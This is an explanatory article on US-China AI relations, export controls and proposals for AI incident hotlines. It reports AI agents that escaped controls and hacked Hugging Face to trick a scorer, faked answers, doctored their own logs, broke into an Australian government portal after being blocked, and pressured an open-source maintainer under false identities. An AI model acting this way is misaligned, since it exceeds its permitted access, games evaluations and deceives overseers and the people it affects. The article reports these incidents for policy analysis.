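# Engagement and decoupling in US-China technology relations and AI risk

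## What engagement and decoupling mean, and how the choice arose

The United States and China are the world's two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each government sees the other as its main rival in the field. Since October 2022, Washington has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The two governments also discuss AI's dangers, and in September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Officials, security analysts and AI researchers disagree about whether the restrictions and the talks help or hinder each other. They mostly argue in terms of "engagement" and "decoupling", but people on the same side often mean different things by these words.

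### Engagement, decoupling and de-risking

Engagement generally means dealing with a rival through talks, exchanges or joint work. The word also has a decades-long history in American debates about China. McCourt (2020), in *The End of Engagement*, describes it as a strategy for incorporating a rising China into the Western-led international order. Davis (2025), in *What Happened to “Engagement” with China?*, a review of a history by the China scholar David Shambaugh, describes a wider range of meanings, from regular contact between American and Chinese counterparts to the more ambitious aim of steering China towards democracy.

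People who say that engagement failed usually mean an ambitious policy. Johnston (2021), in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*, traces their verdict to two claims, that the policy aimed to commit China to the American-led order and that it aimed to liberalise or even democratise the country. In the AI debate, "engagement" mostly has the more modest meaning of talks and joint work on the technology's risks. A hotline for AI accidents can succeed or fail without any change in how China governs itself. Trade is separate from both and is more clearly called "commercial engagement".

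Decoupling means deliberately cutting technology ties, such as trade in chips, investment, joint research and access to AI models. In *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Bateman (2022) distinguishes a strong sense of the word, a total technological divorce, from a weak one, a marginal reduction in how much the two countries depend on each other. In 2022, only a few radicals wanted a total divorce. The main tool of decoupling is export controls, which are laws that ban the sale of listed goods, software or services to a foreign country or require a licence for it. According to Bateman, a control can target the item, the destination country, or the buyer and their purpose, and it can range from an outright ban to a licence that officials grant freely.

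Research ties have also loosened. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a much-criticised programme that investigated Chinese researchers in America for intellectual property theft and foreign interference. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) describes AI research splitting into two spheres, with Britain and Germany drawing closer to the United States but not to China.

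De-risking means cutting only the ties judged dangerous and keeping the rest. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, popularized the term. In *Speech by President von der Leyen on EU-China relations* (2023), she argued that decoupling from China was neither viable nor in Europe's interest, since most of the trade carried no particular risk. She saw risks in sensitive technologies, goods with both civilian and military uses, and investments that force a company to hand over its know-how. She was just as worried about dependence on China, which supplied 98% of the EU's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics.

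A month later Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, adopted the word. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) promised "a small yard and high fence": strict controls on a narrow slice of technology, and ordinary trade outside it. But when he summarized the idea in one sentence, he spoke of resilient supply chains and freedom from coercion, as South China Morning Post's *US seeks to ‘de-risk’ its relationship with China, national security adviser says* reports. De-risking therefore covers two different worries, about what China might obtain and about what it might withhold. The word also leaves open how much technology to restrict. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in his foreword to the Carnegie study whether a partial separation meant severing 15 percent of the ties or 85 percent.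 Officials in Beijing called even narrow controls a "technology blockade".

### Two choices, four combinations

The terms "engagement" and "decoupling" tend to blur two decisions that governments face: whether to trade in advanced technology and whether to cooperate on the risks of AI. Selling a chip adds to the buyer's power, but agreeing on whom to call when an AI system misbehaves need not. Bateman's division of American opinion into restrictionists, cooperationists and centrists shows how easily people can confuse the two decisions. His cooperationists, who include many businesses, want to keep technology ties, but they don't necessarily support AI safety talks, and a restrictionist could strongly favor a hotline.

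| | Cooperate on AI risks | Do not cooperate on AI risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Trade in advanced chips** | China's government, 2026 | US practice before October 2022 |
| **Restrict advanced chips** | Biden administration from late 2023; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, 2026 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024 (nearest fit) |

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that on 17 November 2026 Beijing threatened countermeasures against a new American chip rule, and that two days later, after Xi and Trump met, it called for closer coordination on AI safety. China's commitment to trade has limits, since it has long restricted foreign technology at home and has its own export controls on minerals.

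In November 2026 the United States moved to cooperate with China and restrict it at the same time. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent announced a dialogue with China on AI, including an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, and described the American aim as "de-risk, not to decouple", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The new chip rule followed six days later. Sullivan had said in 2023 that competition required open lines of communication, but the shared problems he listed were climate, economic stability, health and food, and did not include AI. Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI that November.

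The nearest example of restriction without cooperation is a 2024 recommendation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at most mental tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the proposal as evidence that a race narrative has taken hold in America. The example fits only loosely, because a government trying to build AGI first can still talk to its rival, though it has strong reasons to share little.

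Hardly anyone defends the remaining combination as a doctrine, but it was the situation until 2022, with American firms selling most Chinese customers their best AI chips and the two governments holding no talks devoted to AI risk. The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal* notes that Jensen Huang, who led the chip company Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, was a prominent opponent of limits on sales to China. But a person can oppose chip limits and favour safety talks, so his opposition is consistent with any position in the upper row.

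### Why chips are at the centre

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, takes many of these chips working together for weeks or months. American companies, Nvidia above all, design the leading chips, but American factories make few of them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply, and South Korean firms provide much of the specialised memory. By Sullivan's count, the United States made only around 10 percent of the world's semiconductors in 2023. American controls therefore depend on the reach of US law over foreign companies and on the consent of a few allies. China has its own designers and factories, led by Huawei and SMIC, but their chips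 are less advanced.

Chips are one layer of the AI stack, which also includes data, energy, cloud computing and skilled people. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, argues that near-monopolies exist at every layer and that no state other than the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to all of them, however much it spends. This is a large part of why those two lead. Even they are not fully independent, since the United States relies on Taiwanese factories and Chinese minerals. Späth also holds that for these two countries, unlike the rest, AI is a contest with a single winner. But *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, finds that none of the governments or companies involved has a clear idea of what winning would look like.

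Models are much harder to control than chips. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can download and run such a model, and no government can recall the copies. The Beijing company Moonshot AI has released models this way. Open models have repeatedly come close to frontier performance within months, a pattern Späth compares to a rubber band. Developers can also copy some of a rival's abilities by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

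Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. The "superintelligence" dialogue that Bessent announced therefore covers systems already in use.

### From engagement to chip controls

The United States began controlling technology exports to communist states early in the Cold War, and it set up a joint committee with its allies, COCOM, to coordinate the controls. The opening to China began with President Richard Nixon's visit in 1972, and its first purpose was to weaken the Soviet Union. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's adviser, insisted that the communiqué from the visit also include scientific and economic exchange. The two countries established full diplomatic relations in 1979 and signed an agreement on science and technology the same year.

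Engagement became a formal policy only after Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. President George H. W. Bush, trying to save the relationship, argued that commerce would in time bring political freedom. President Bill Clinton at first tried linkage, making progress on one issue depend on concessions in another. China would keep its trade privileges only if it improved its human rights record. American companies lobbied against this condition, and Clinton dropped it in 1994. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and foreigners invested heavily there.

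Attitudes towards China hardened in Washington in the mid-2010s. Bateman attributes the change to two trends that coincided: American officials came to see China as a threat, because of its military build-up, theft of trade secrets and repression at home, and governments everywhere began to treat technology as an arena of struggle between states. By the end of Barack Obama's presidency the United States was blocking Chinese bids for American chip companies. Obama had welcomed China's rise in his 2015 National Security Strategy, but Donald Trump called the country a "revisionist power" in his 2017 strategy. Trump started a trade war in January 2018, and in 2019 his administration restricted exports to Huawei, then the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment.

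Scholars disagree about when engagement ended. Nye (2024) traces its decline to the financial crisis of 2008, which convinced Chinese elites that America was fading. Davis treats the 2017 strategy as the formal end but puts the real break on 16 March 2020, the day Trump called Covid "the China virus". McCourt, who drew on more than 100 interviews with American China specialists, focuses more on who was giving the advice. He argues that engagement was also a web of links between government, think tanks, universities and business, and that the Trump administration cut many of them and brought in advisers from outside the mainstream. If he is right, experts who had spent their careers talking to Beijing also lost much of their standing at home because of the change in policy.

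Biden kept Trump's restrictions and added to them. On 7 October 2022 his administration barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The current argument over AI dates from that decision.

Trump's return to office brought a second, more severe trade war. In the spring of 2025 the two sides raised tariffs to a level that Bessent likened to an embargo, according to Euro2day's *Mπέσεντ*, a Greek account of his interview with the Financial Times. A first truce weakened when China answered new American export restrictions with sweeping controls on rare earths. The Standard reported in October that American officials had urged China to reverse course so that the United States would not have to take steps to decouple. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month and agreed to lower tariffs, and the United States agreed to pause new technology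 restrictions in return for a steady supply of Chinese minerals. They have since extended the deal to 10 January 2027.

The two presidents met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and they expect to meet again in Miami in December. Over those months, trade and talks on AI risk moved forward while chip policy moved towards decoupling. The rule of 16 November aims to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* stressed that domestic politics may further limit what Trump can do, since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November.

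### The shared risks, and who talks about them

Four dangers come up again and again in proposals for cooperation.

- Misuse: criminals or terrorists use AI to mount cyberattacks or to make biological weapons.
- Loss of control: an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it.
- Accidents mistaken for attacks: one country's AI malfunctions inside the other's networks, and the victim assumes intent.
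- Military use: AI speeds up targeting and command until people have too little time to judge.

Some of this has already happened on a small scale. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety as rogue bots and Nvidia scandal* (2026), OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, admitted in 2026 that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Some industry insiders in the same article said Chinese models are not yet sophisticated enough to go rogue, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought they were still capable of "some real trouble." According to Späth, the Pentagon's Maven system helped planners select over 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026.

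Diplomats classify talks about such risks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, who speak carefully because they can commit their governments. Track 2 talks are between private experts, such as scientists, scholars or retired generals, who are freer to try out ideas because they cannot commit anyone. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts. Any of these may need a broker, a third party that brings the rivals together, carries messages, hosts the talks or vouches for what each side says.

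Any promise made in these talks raises the problem of verification, which means checking that the other side is keeping its word without relying on what it says. Arms control inspectors could count missiles and bombers, but AI has nothing as easy to count, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and the existing measures of what a model can do are imprecise and often wrong.

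## The case for engagement

Most people who argue for talks with China about AI risk expect the two countries to keep competing. They argue that some dangers would hurt both countries whoever is ahead, and that neither government can contain them alone. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, made this case for the Carnegie Endowment on the eve of the Beijing summit in May. He wanted talks limited to the most extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them. He ruled out "chips for safety", a deal in which Washington would ease its export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and he called a grand bargain to relax the whole AI competition neither realistic nor desirable.

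Singer claims only that talks can reduce particular dangers. A more ambitious claim is that cooperation on AI can steady the whole relationship. Officials who work on one problem together get to know their counterparts and learn whether they keep small promises, and some of the confidence this builds may carry over into disputes about trade or Taiwan. Few American experts make this claim in its strongest form. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought dialogue could build some confidence, but that the thin results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship can support.

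If talks kept a single accident from escalating, that would be enough to show that the modest claim is right, but showing that the ambitious one is right would require evidence that goodwill on AI can survive a serious dispute about something else.

Chinese scholars and officials tend to combine the two claims and tie both to trade. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) argue that export controls and "technological blockades" have failed to stop AI from spreading, and have made countries less able and less willing to cooperate on safety. Their paper, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, was written for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based body with close ties to the Chinese government. They also want the United Nations at the centre of any safety system, whereas Singer wants the two leading powers to talk first. By Singer's account, Chinese diplomats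 went to the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, hoping to get the export controls lifted, while the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks.

### Harms that cross borders

A model that can find flaws in banking software endangers banks everywhere, and the government of a country it harms may have no authority over the company that built it. That government then depends on the rules and competence of another country's regulators. Zeng and his co-authors make the point from the Chinese side, arguing that one country's rules struggle to constrain AI and that no country can escape its effects.

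Singer's evidence is mostly about hacking. By May 2026 the American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Treasury Secretary Bessent had warned banks to prepare for AI-driven attacks. Singer expected Chinese models to reach similar abilities soon. If a Chinese developer releases such a model with open weights, Americans have a direct interest in how well the developer tested it first, and Chinese banks have the same interest in American testing.

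British tests in July showed another way that AI agents could harm both countries. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents given a cybersecurity challenge by the UK's AI Security Institute took unauthorised action against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the volunteer who maintained it, who refused. Programmers in both China and America build on shared open-source code, so an agent that fooled a maintainer could have harmed companies in both countries. Investigators found no actual harm. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure doesn't show how often products on sale misbehave.

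Zeng and colleagues also report that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. These counts come from an OECD monitor that draws on news coverage, and journalists wrote far more about AI in 2024 than in 2019, so the figures are weaker evidence of a real increase than they appear.

Singer compares testing a model to crash-testing a car, except that the tests are immature and models keep changing after release, as developers update them and users discover new abilities. He thinks the two sides could usefully compare in talks how they organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. He thinks they should not share the prompts that draw sensitive data out of a model, or any specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that would make misuse easier. He believes China now has something to exchange. Shanghai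 AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, said their results resembled his company's.

The benefit may be small. Each government could test its own country's models without talking to anyone, and an AI laboratory that learns of a danger may release the model anyway. Singer himself says that some of the most useful protections, such as better security at biological laboratories, need the whole world to adopt them.

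### Accidents that look like attacks

Talks are more clearly useful after an AI agent has broken into a foreign computer system. If the agent's developer has not noticed, the victim has to guess who did it and why, and a government that blames a rival may retaliate. Two incidents in 2026 partly fit this pattern.

In July, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems so hard that its designers suspected some had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets.

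*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, learned from the records. About 1,200 agents had sent each other 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. They already knew how to fake answers to the hacking problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting the fakes. They also tampered with the logs of their own actions.

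The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. By 16 July, Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement. That day the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but it could not identify the model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and admitted this on 21 July. For about a week, neither company had known whose agents carried out the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, so they used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

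The Australian case moved more slowly. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* gives the dates. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine during an internal evaluation when a government website blocked its access to some of the data. The agent bypassed the restriction and got into the infrastructure behind the Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, and took another 30 days to tell the Australian government, by emailing a public mailbox. The country's cyber intelligence agency learned of it on 15 September. According to Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*, OpenAI said that the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, but no patient records. Australian systems had not detected the intrusion.

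CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The news broke on the second day of Xi's visit to Washington. Alpert, in *US v China*, saw the breach as a sign that hostile acts could occur without any political decision.

Neither incident set off an international crisis, but the victims were an American company and an American ally. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that the same attack by a Chinese company's model "would be an international crisis." In Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, Zilan Qian of the think tank GovAI imagined an American agent hacking a Chinese website, or the reverse, and argued that each government needs a way to convince the other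 that it did not order the attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing worried that the less the two countries trust each other, the harder it becomes to tell a faulty model from a deliberate act. The same article reports that Chinese observers care much more about a warning system for such incidents than about American executives' talk of human extinction, which many regard as self-serving and a pretext for holding China back.

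The dates in both cases show a difficulty with this argument, which is that a government can only pass on what it knows. On 13 July no American official could have called Beijing to explain the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not yet worked out that its own agents were responsible. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents at home. An incident channel would not have much to carry until they did. The two governments would also need common terms. In October three American agencies took a step towards these by defining "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent breaks the limits on its task or on human oversight without instructions from its operator or an attacker.

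Another problem is that the government receiving a warning call may not believe it, since a government that had ordered an attack would also say that its AI had malfunctioned. The caller could offer logs as proof, but the agents in the Hugging Face case had doctored theirs. A call cannot by itself establish whether the attack was intended, but it still gives time for an investigation, which may be enough to prevent a hasty response.

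AI can also mislead a government about its rival even when no machine has attacked anything. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that in the spring, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the American military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* explains that an analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo, the chatbot had made up the nuclear components, and the analyst had used AI again to format the result as a normal intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials took a closer look at the report and called off the operation.

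Talks with Beijing played no part in stopping it, so the episode is at least as strong an argument for better checks inside the Pentagon as for talks. Still, it shows how close an AI error may come to causing an armed confrontation between the two countries. Sources told CNN that comparable errors had happened before.

Some specialists take the intrusions more calmly. In KIRO 7's *AI models' breakout from human control brings a told-you-so moment*, the computer scientist John Thickstun points out that the skills that make a model good at attacks also make it good at defence, and that a company that needs to raise money benefits from a frightening story about its technology. Others in the report want more dialogue between America and China. Nate Soares, who has long warned of AI catastrophe, calls the attack a "warning shot" and says heeding it would probably take global collaboration.

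### Race pressure and the security dilemma

In a security dilemma, each state's efforts to protect itself make its rival feel less safe, so the rival responds in kind and both end up worse off, even if neither wants a fight. Rendall and colleagues apply the idea to superintelligence. If leaders believe that whoever builds it first could dominate the world, each has reason to fear coming second. But a developer who ignores safety can build such a system faster, so developers in a hurry spend less time and money on safety research, keep their results secret and loosen the restraints on their systems. The secrecy makes public debate about the dangers harder, and rivalry hinders joint safety research. Even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

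A race could bring other disasters. America might lose it, or it might lead to war, because automated weapons shorten the time for decisions and neither side can measure the other's AI, so both might think they would win. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear power over what still looks like a harmless research programme, but they think that could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They also note that because so many advanced chips come from Taiwan, a race would make a crisis there more dangerous.

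Their most disputable claim is that there is little public sign of Beijing racing to superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge scholar who led the World Internet Conference study with Zeng, for the view that American-linked actors constructed the race story almost entirely. Washington has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on powerful chips. They fear that enough American talk of a race will start one. McGuire's reading fits awkwardly with their view of China. He thinks China is close enough behind to believe that it can catch up, and a country can compete hard for the best models without aiming for superintelligence.

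Rendall and colleagues also answer Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who in 2024 argued for racing. He wrote that a healthy American lead would leave time to get safety right, because America could slow down near the end and stay in front. They reply that this assumes China would not start a war to stop America from winning, and that the American government would actually use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign of the latter under Trump.

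#### A worked example

A simple game shows when talks could change what two rivals do. The payoffs and probabilities are illustrative. Two countries each choose between restraint and racing. If both choose restraint, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 5. A catastrophe subtracts 20 from each country's result, and it can happen only if at least one country races. In the low-risk version, the chance of catastrophe is 5% if one country races and 10% if both do. In the high-risk version, the chances are 20% and 30%. The table gives each country's average result.

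| Choices | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races: result for the racer | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 | 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 20 = 4 |
| One races: result for the other | 0.95 × 0 − 0.05 × 20 = −1 | 0.80 × 0 − 0.20 × 20 = −4 |
| Both race | 0.90 × 5 − 0.10 × 20 = 2.5 | 0.70 × 5 − 0.30 × 20 = −2.5 |

When the risk is low, racing is always the better choice. It yields 8.5 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 2.5 instead of −1 if the rival races. So both sides race and get 2.5 each, although each would get 6 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise of restraint does little to prevent it, because each side gains by breaking the promise even when certain that the other will keep it. Talks would have to produce penalties for racing, or inspections good enough to trigger them.

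When risk is high, the best choice depends on what the rival does. Restraint yields 6 and racing yields 4 if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, restraint yields −4 and racing −2.5. This is an assurance game, in which each side will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 6q − 4(1 − q) from restraint and 4q − 2.5(1 − q) from racing, so restraint is better once q passes 3/7, or about 43%. Talks that raised a government's estimate of q from 35% to 50% would therefore lead it to hold back instead of racing.

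Evidence about the danger could also change whether governments race. With these payoffs, restraint becomes the best reply to restraint once the risk from a lone racer passes about 13%, where 10(1 − p) − 20p falls below 6. Two governments that both thought the risk was 5% would have no reason to hold back, so results from shared tests could change their choices even if neither came to trust the other more. Nobody knows whether the real risk is above or below that threshold. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

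Fear of defeat makes assurance much harder. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable, much as some Americans in the Cold War said "better dead than Red". If losing the race is as bad as the catastrophe, the loser gets −20 instead of 0. In the high-risk game, a government should then hold back only if it is about 90% sure its rival will too. A warning line and a few meetings on testing are unlikely to produce that confidence.

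Some helpful steps need no agreement between the two countries. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been an American disaster too. Rendall and colleagues want governments to share methods for keeping AI under control in the same way. No state gains when its rival loses control of a powerful system, and giving the methods away would signal that the giver does not want a race. The comparison holds only in part, because a method that makes an AI system obey may well make it more useful to an army, whereas a lock on a warhead does not make the warhead more powerful.

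### What each side learns by talking

Talks can help a government find out whether its rival is racing, and some former American officials consider that reason enough to hold them. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She called dialogue a matter of American "self-preservation" because it gives "visibility into where China is going" with AI, how it is getting there and what has failed. If the United States stopped talking, she said, it would lose its chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

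Even a bad meeting has some value, because it can show what the other side wants. The Geneva talks, for example, revealed what China wanted most. This argument for engagement is the one most likely to appeal to people who distrust Beijing, because it doesn't depend on goodwill or a signed agreement.

Using the talks to gather intelligence conflicts with the hope of building confidence, though. Chinese officials can read Chu's remarks too, and if they expect the Americans to look for weaknesses, they have good reason to send diplomats with prepared statements instead of engineers. They can also use the talks to learn about American laboratories. Singer proposes deciding in advance what each side will withhold, and having the leading American developers help the government protect trade secrets. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggested to VOA that the two governments begin by discussing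 how each sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them. A country can explain this without revealing how capable its best models are, and it is also the information a worried rival most needs.

### What the Cold War agreements did

Supporters of talks often cite the Cold War. Graham Allison, the Harvard scholar best known for his study of the Cuban missile crisis, told Channel 4 News that the way both sides backed away from war in 1962 gives him hope about AI, though he added that there is a long way to go.

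The hotline came out of that crisis, in which important messages had taken hours to arrive. Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line, which used teleprinters so that each side would have a written text. During the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to investigate. Without this message, the Soviets might have thought that America was joining the war. Zilan Qian wants a similar way to explain quickly that an alarming act by an AI agent is not what it looks like.

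The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more routine danger, American and Soviet warships shadowing and harassing each other. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the Walker, had collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's ships and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at those ships. Each navy had to give notice of dangerous activities on the high seas, and the two met every year to review complaints. Serious incidents became rarer, though Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988.

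This history supports the modest claim much better than the ambitious one. The 1972 agreement came at the height of détente, the relaxation of tension between the superpowers, and was more a result of détente than a cause of it. Détente collapsed by the end of the decade. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest, but the invasion continued. The hotline stayed open and the navies kept meeting. Both arrangements probably lasted because they were so narrow that neither side had much to gain by cancelling them. Their narrowness also meant that they had little influence on what the superpowers did in Africa, in Afghanistan or with their nuclear arsenals.

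Neither the hotline nor the Incidents at Sea Agreement required counting weapons. The agreement governed how captains behaved when their ships met, but left both navies free to build as many ships as they liked. Sceptics object that AI, unlike missiles and ships, cannot be counted. This is a serious problem for any treaty that limits how powerful AI systems may become, but it is a weaker objection to following these two precedents.

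The comparison is weaker when it comes to identifying who is responsible. A captain who had to swerve knew whose ship had come too close, and both navies could give orders to the ships involved. AI agents don't show who operates them, and private companies run most of them. In July 2026, OpenAI took until the 20th to identify its own agents. An AI version of the 1972 rules would therefore require governments to monitor companies far more closely than either superpower had to monitor its own destroyers.

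A hotline also works only if both sides answer it, and China has a worse record of answering than the Soviet Union did. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused the call, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

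## The case for decoupling

Export controls, unlike a hotline, don't require China's consent, which is much of their appeal to Americans who don't expect China to keep promises about AI. Most of these Americans want to deny China the chips, chipmaking tools and access to American models that would let it catch up over the next few years.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made this case at greater length than most officials. At Davos in January 2026, he compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Observer, *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration*, 2026). In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Amodei wrote that his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or very deep repression of its own people. Anthropic competes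 with Chinese developers, so he also has a commercial interest in holding them back. David Sacks, the former White House AI "czar", has accused the company of lobbying for that reason, which Amodei denies (Shepard and Eastland, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*).

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on two possible futures, makes the full case for decoupling. With less compute, Chinese developers will build fewer frontier models, or build them later, and the American lead will grow. A long lead keeps the most powerful AI away from China's military for longer, gives American developers time to work on safety, and gives Washington more leverage in later negotiations. Officials rely mainly on the military argument.

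### How the chip controls work

Controls can work because few companies make the essential parts. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each item on the main international list of dual-use nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Two of the tightest bottlenecks are high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor, and ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits and which China has never been able to buy. Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips with older deep ultraviolet machines, but in smaller quantities and with more defects. Those older machines need foreign servicing, which Anthropic wants the US government to cut off.

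The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the rules, said in October 2022 that the first ones would restrict China's ability to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). The rules covered a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on processing performance and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. To score performance, BIS multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version that calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly, which kept it legal.

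A year later BIS dropped the communication test and added a limit on performance density, roughly the score divided by the chip's area. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that this was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many smaller chips. The 2023 rules also applied to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Officials reviewed licence applications for China with a "presumption of denial", meaning they refused a licence unless the applicant could justify an exception.

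American law reaches factories abroad through the foreign direct product rule. A chip made in Taiwan can fall under American jurisdiction if American software or equipment helped to produce it, even if it never passes through the United States. In December 2024 BIS extended this principle to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American-origin chip, and told exporters to presume that every machine contains one. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the new rules affected virtually all such machines. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 names to the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations.

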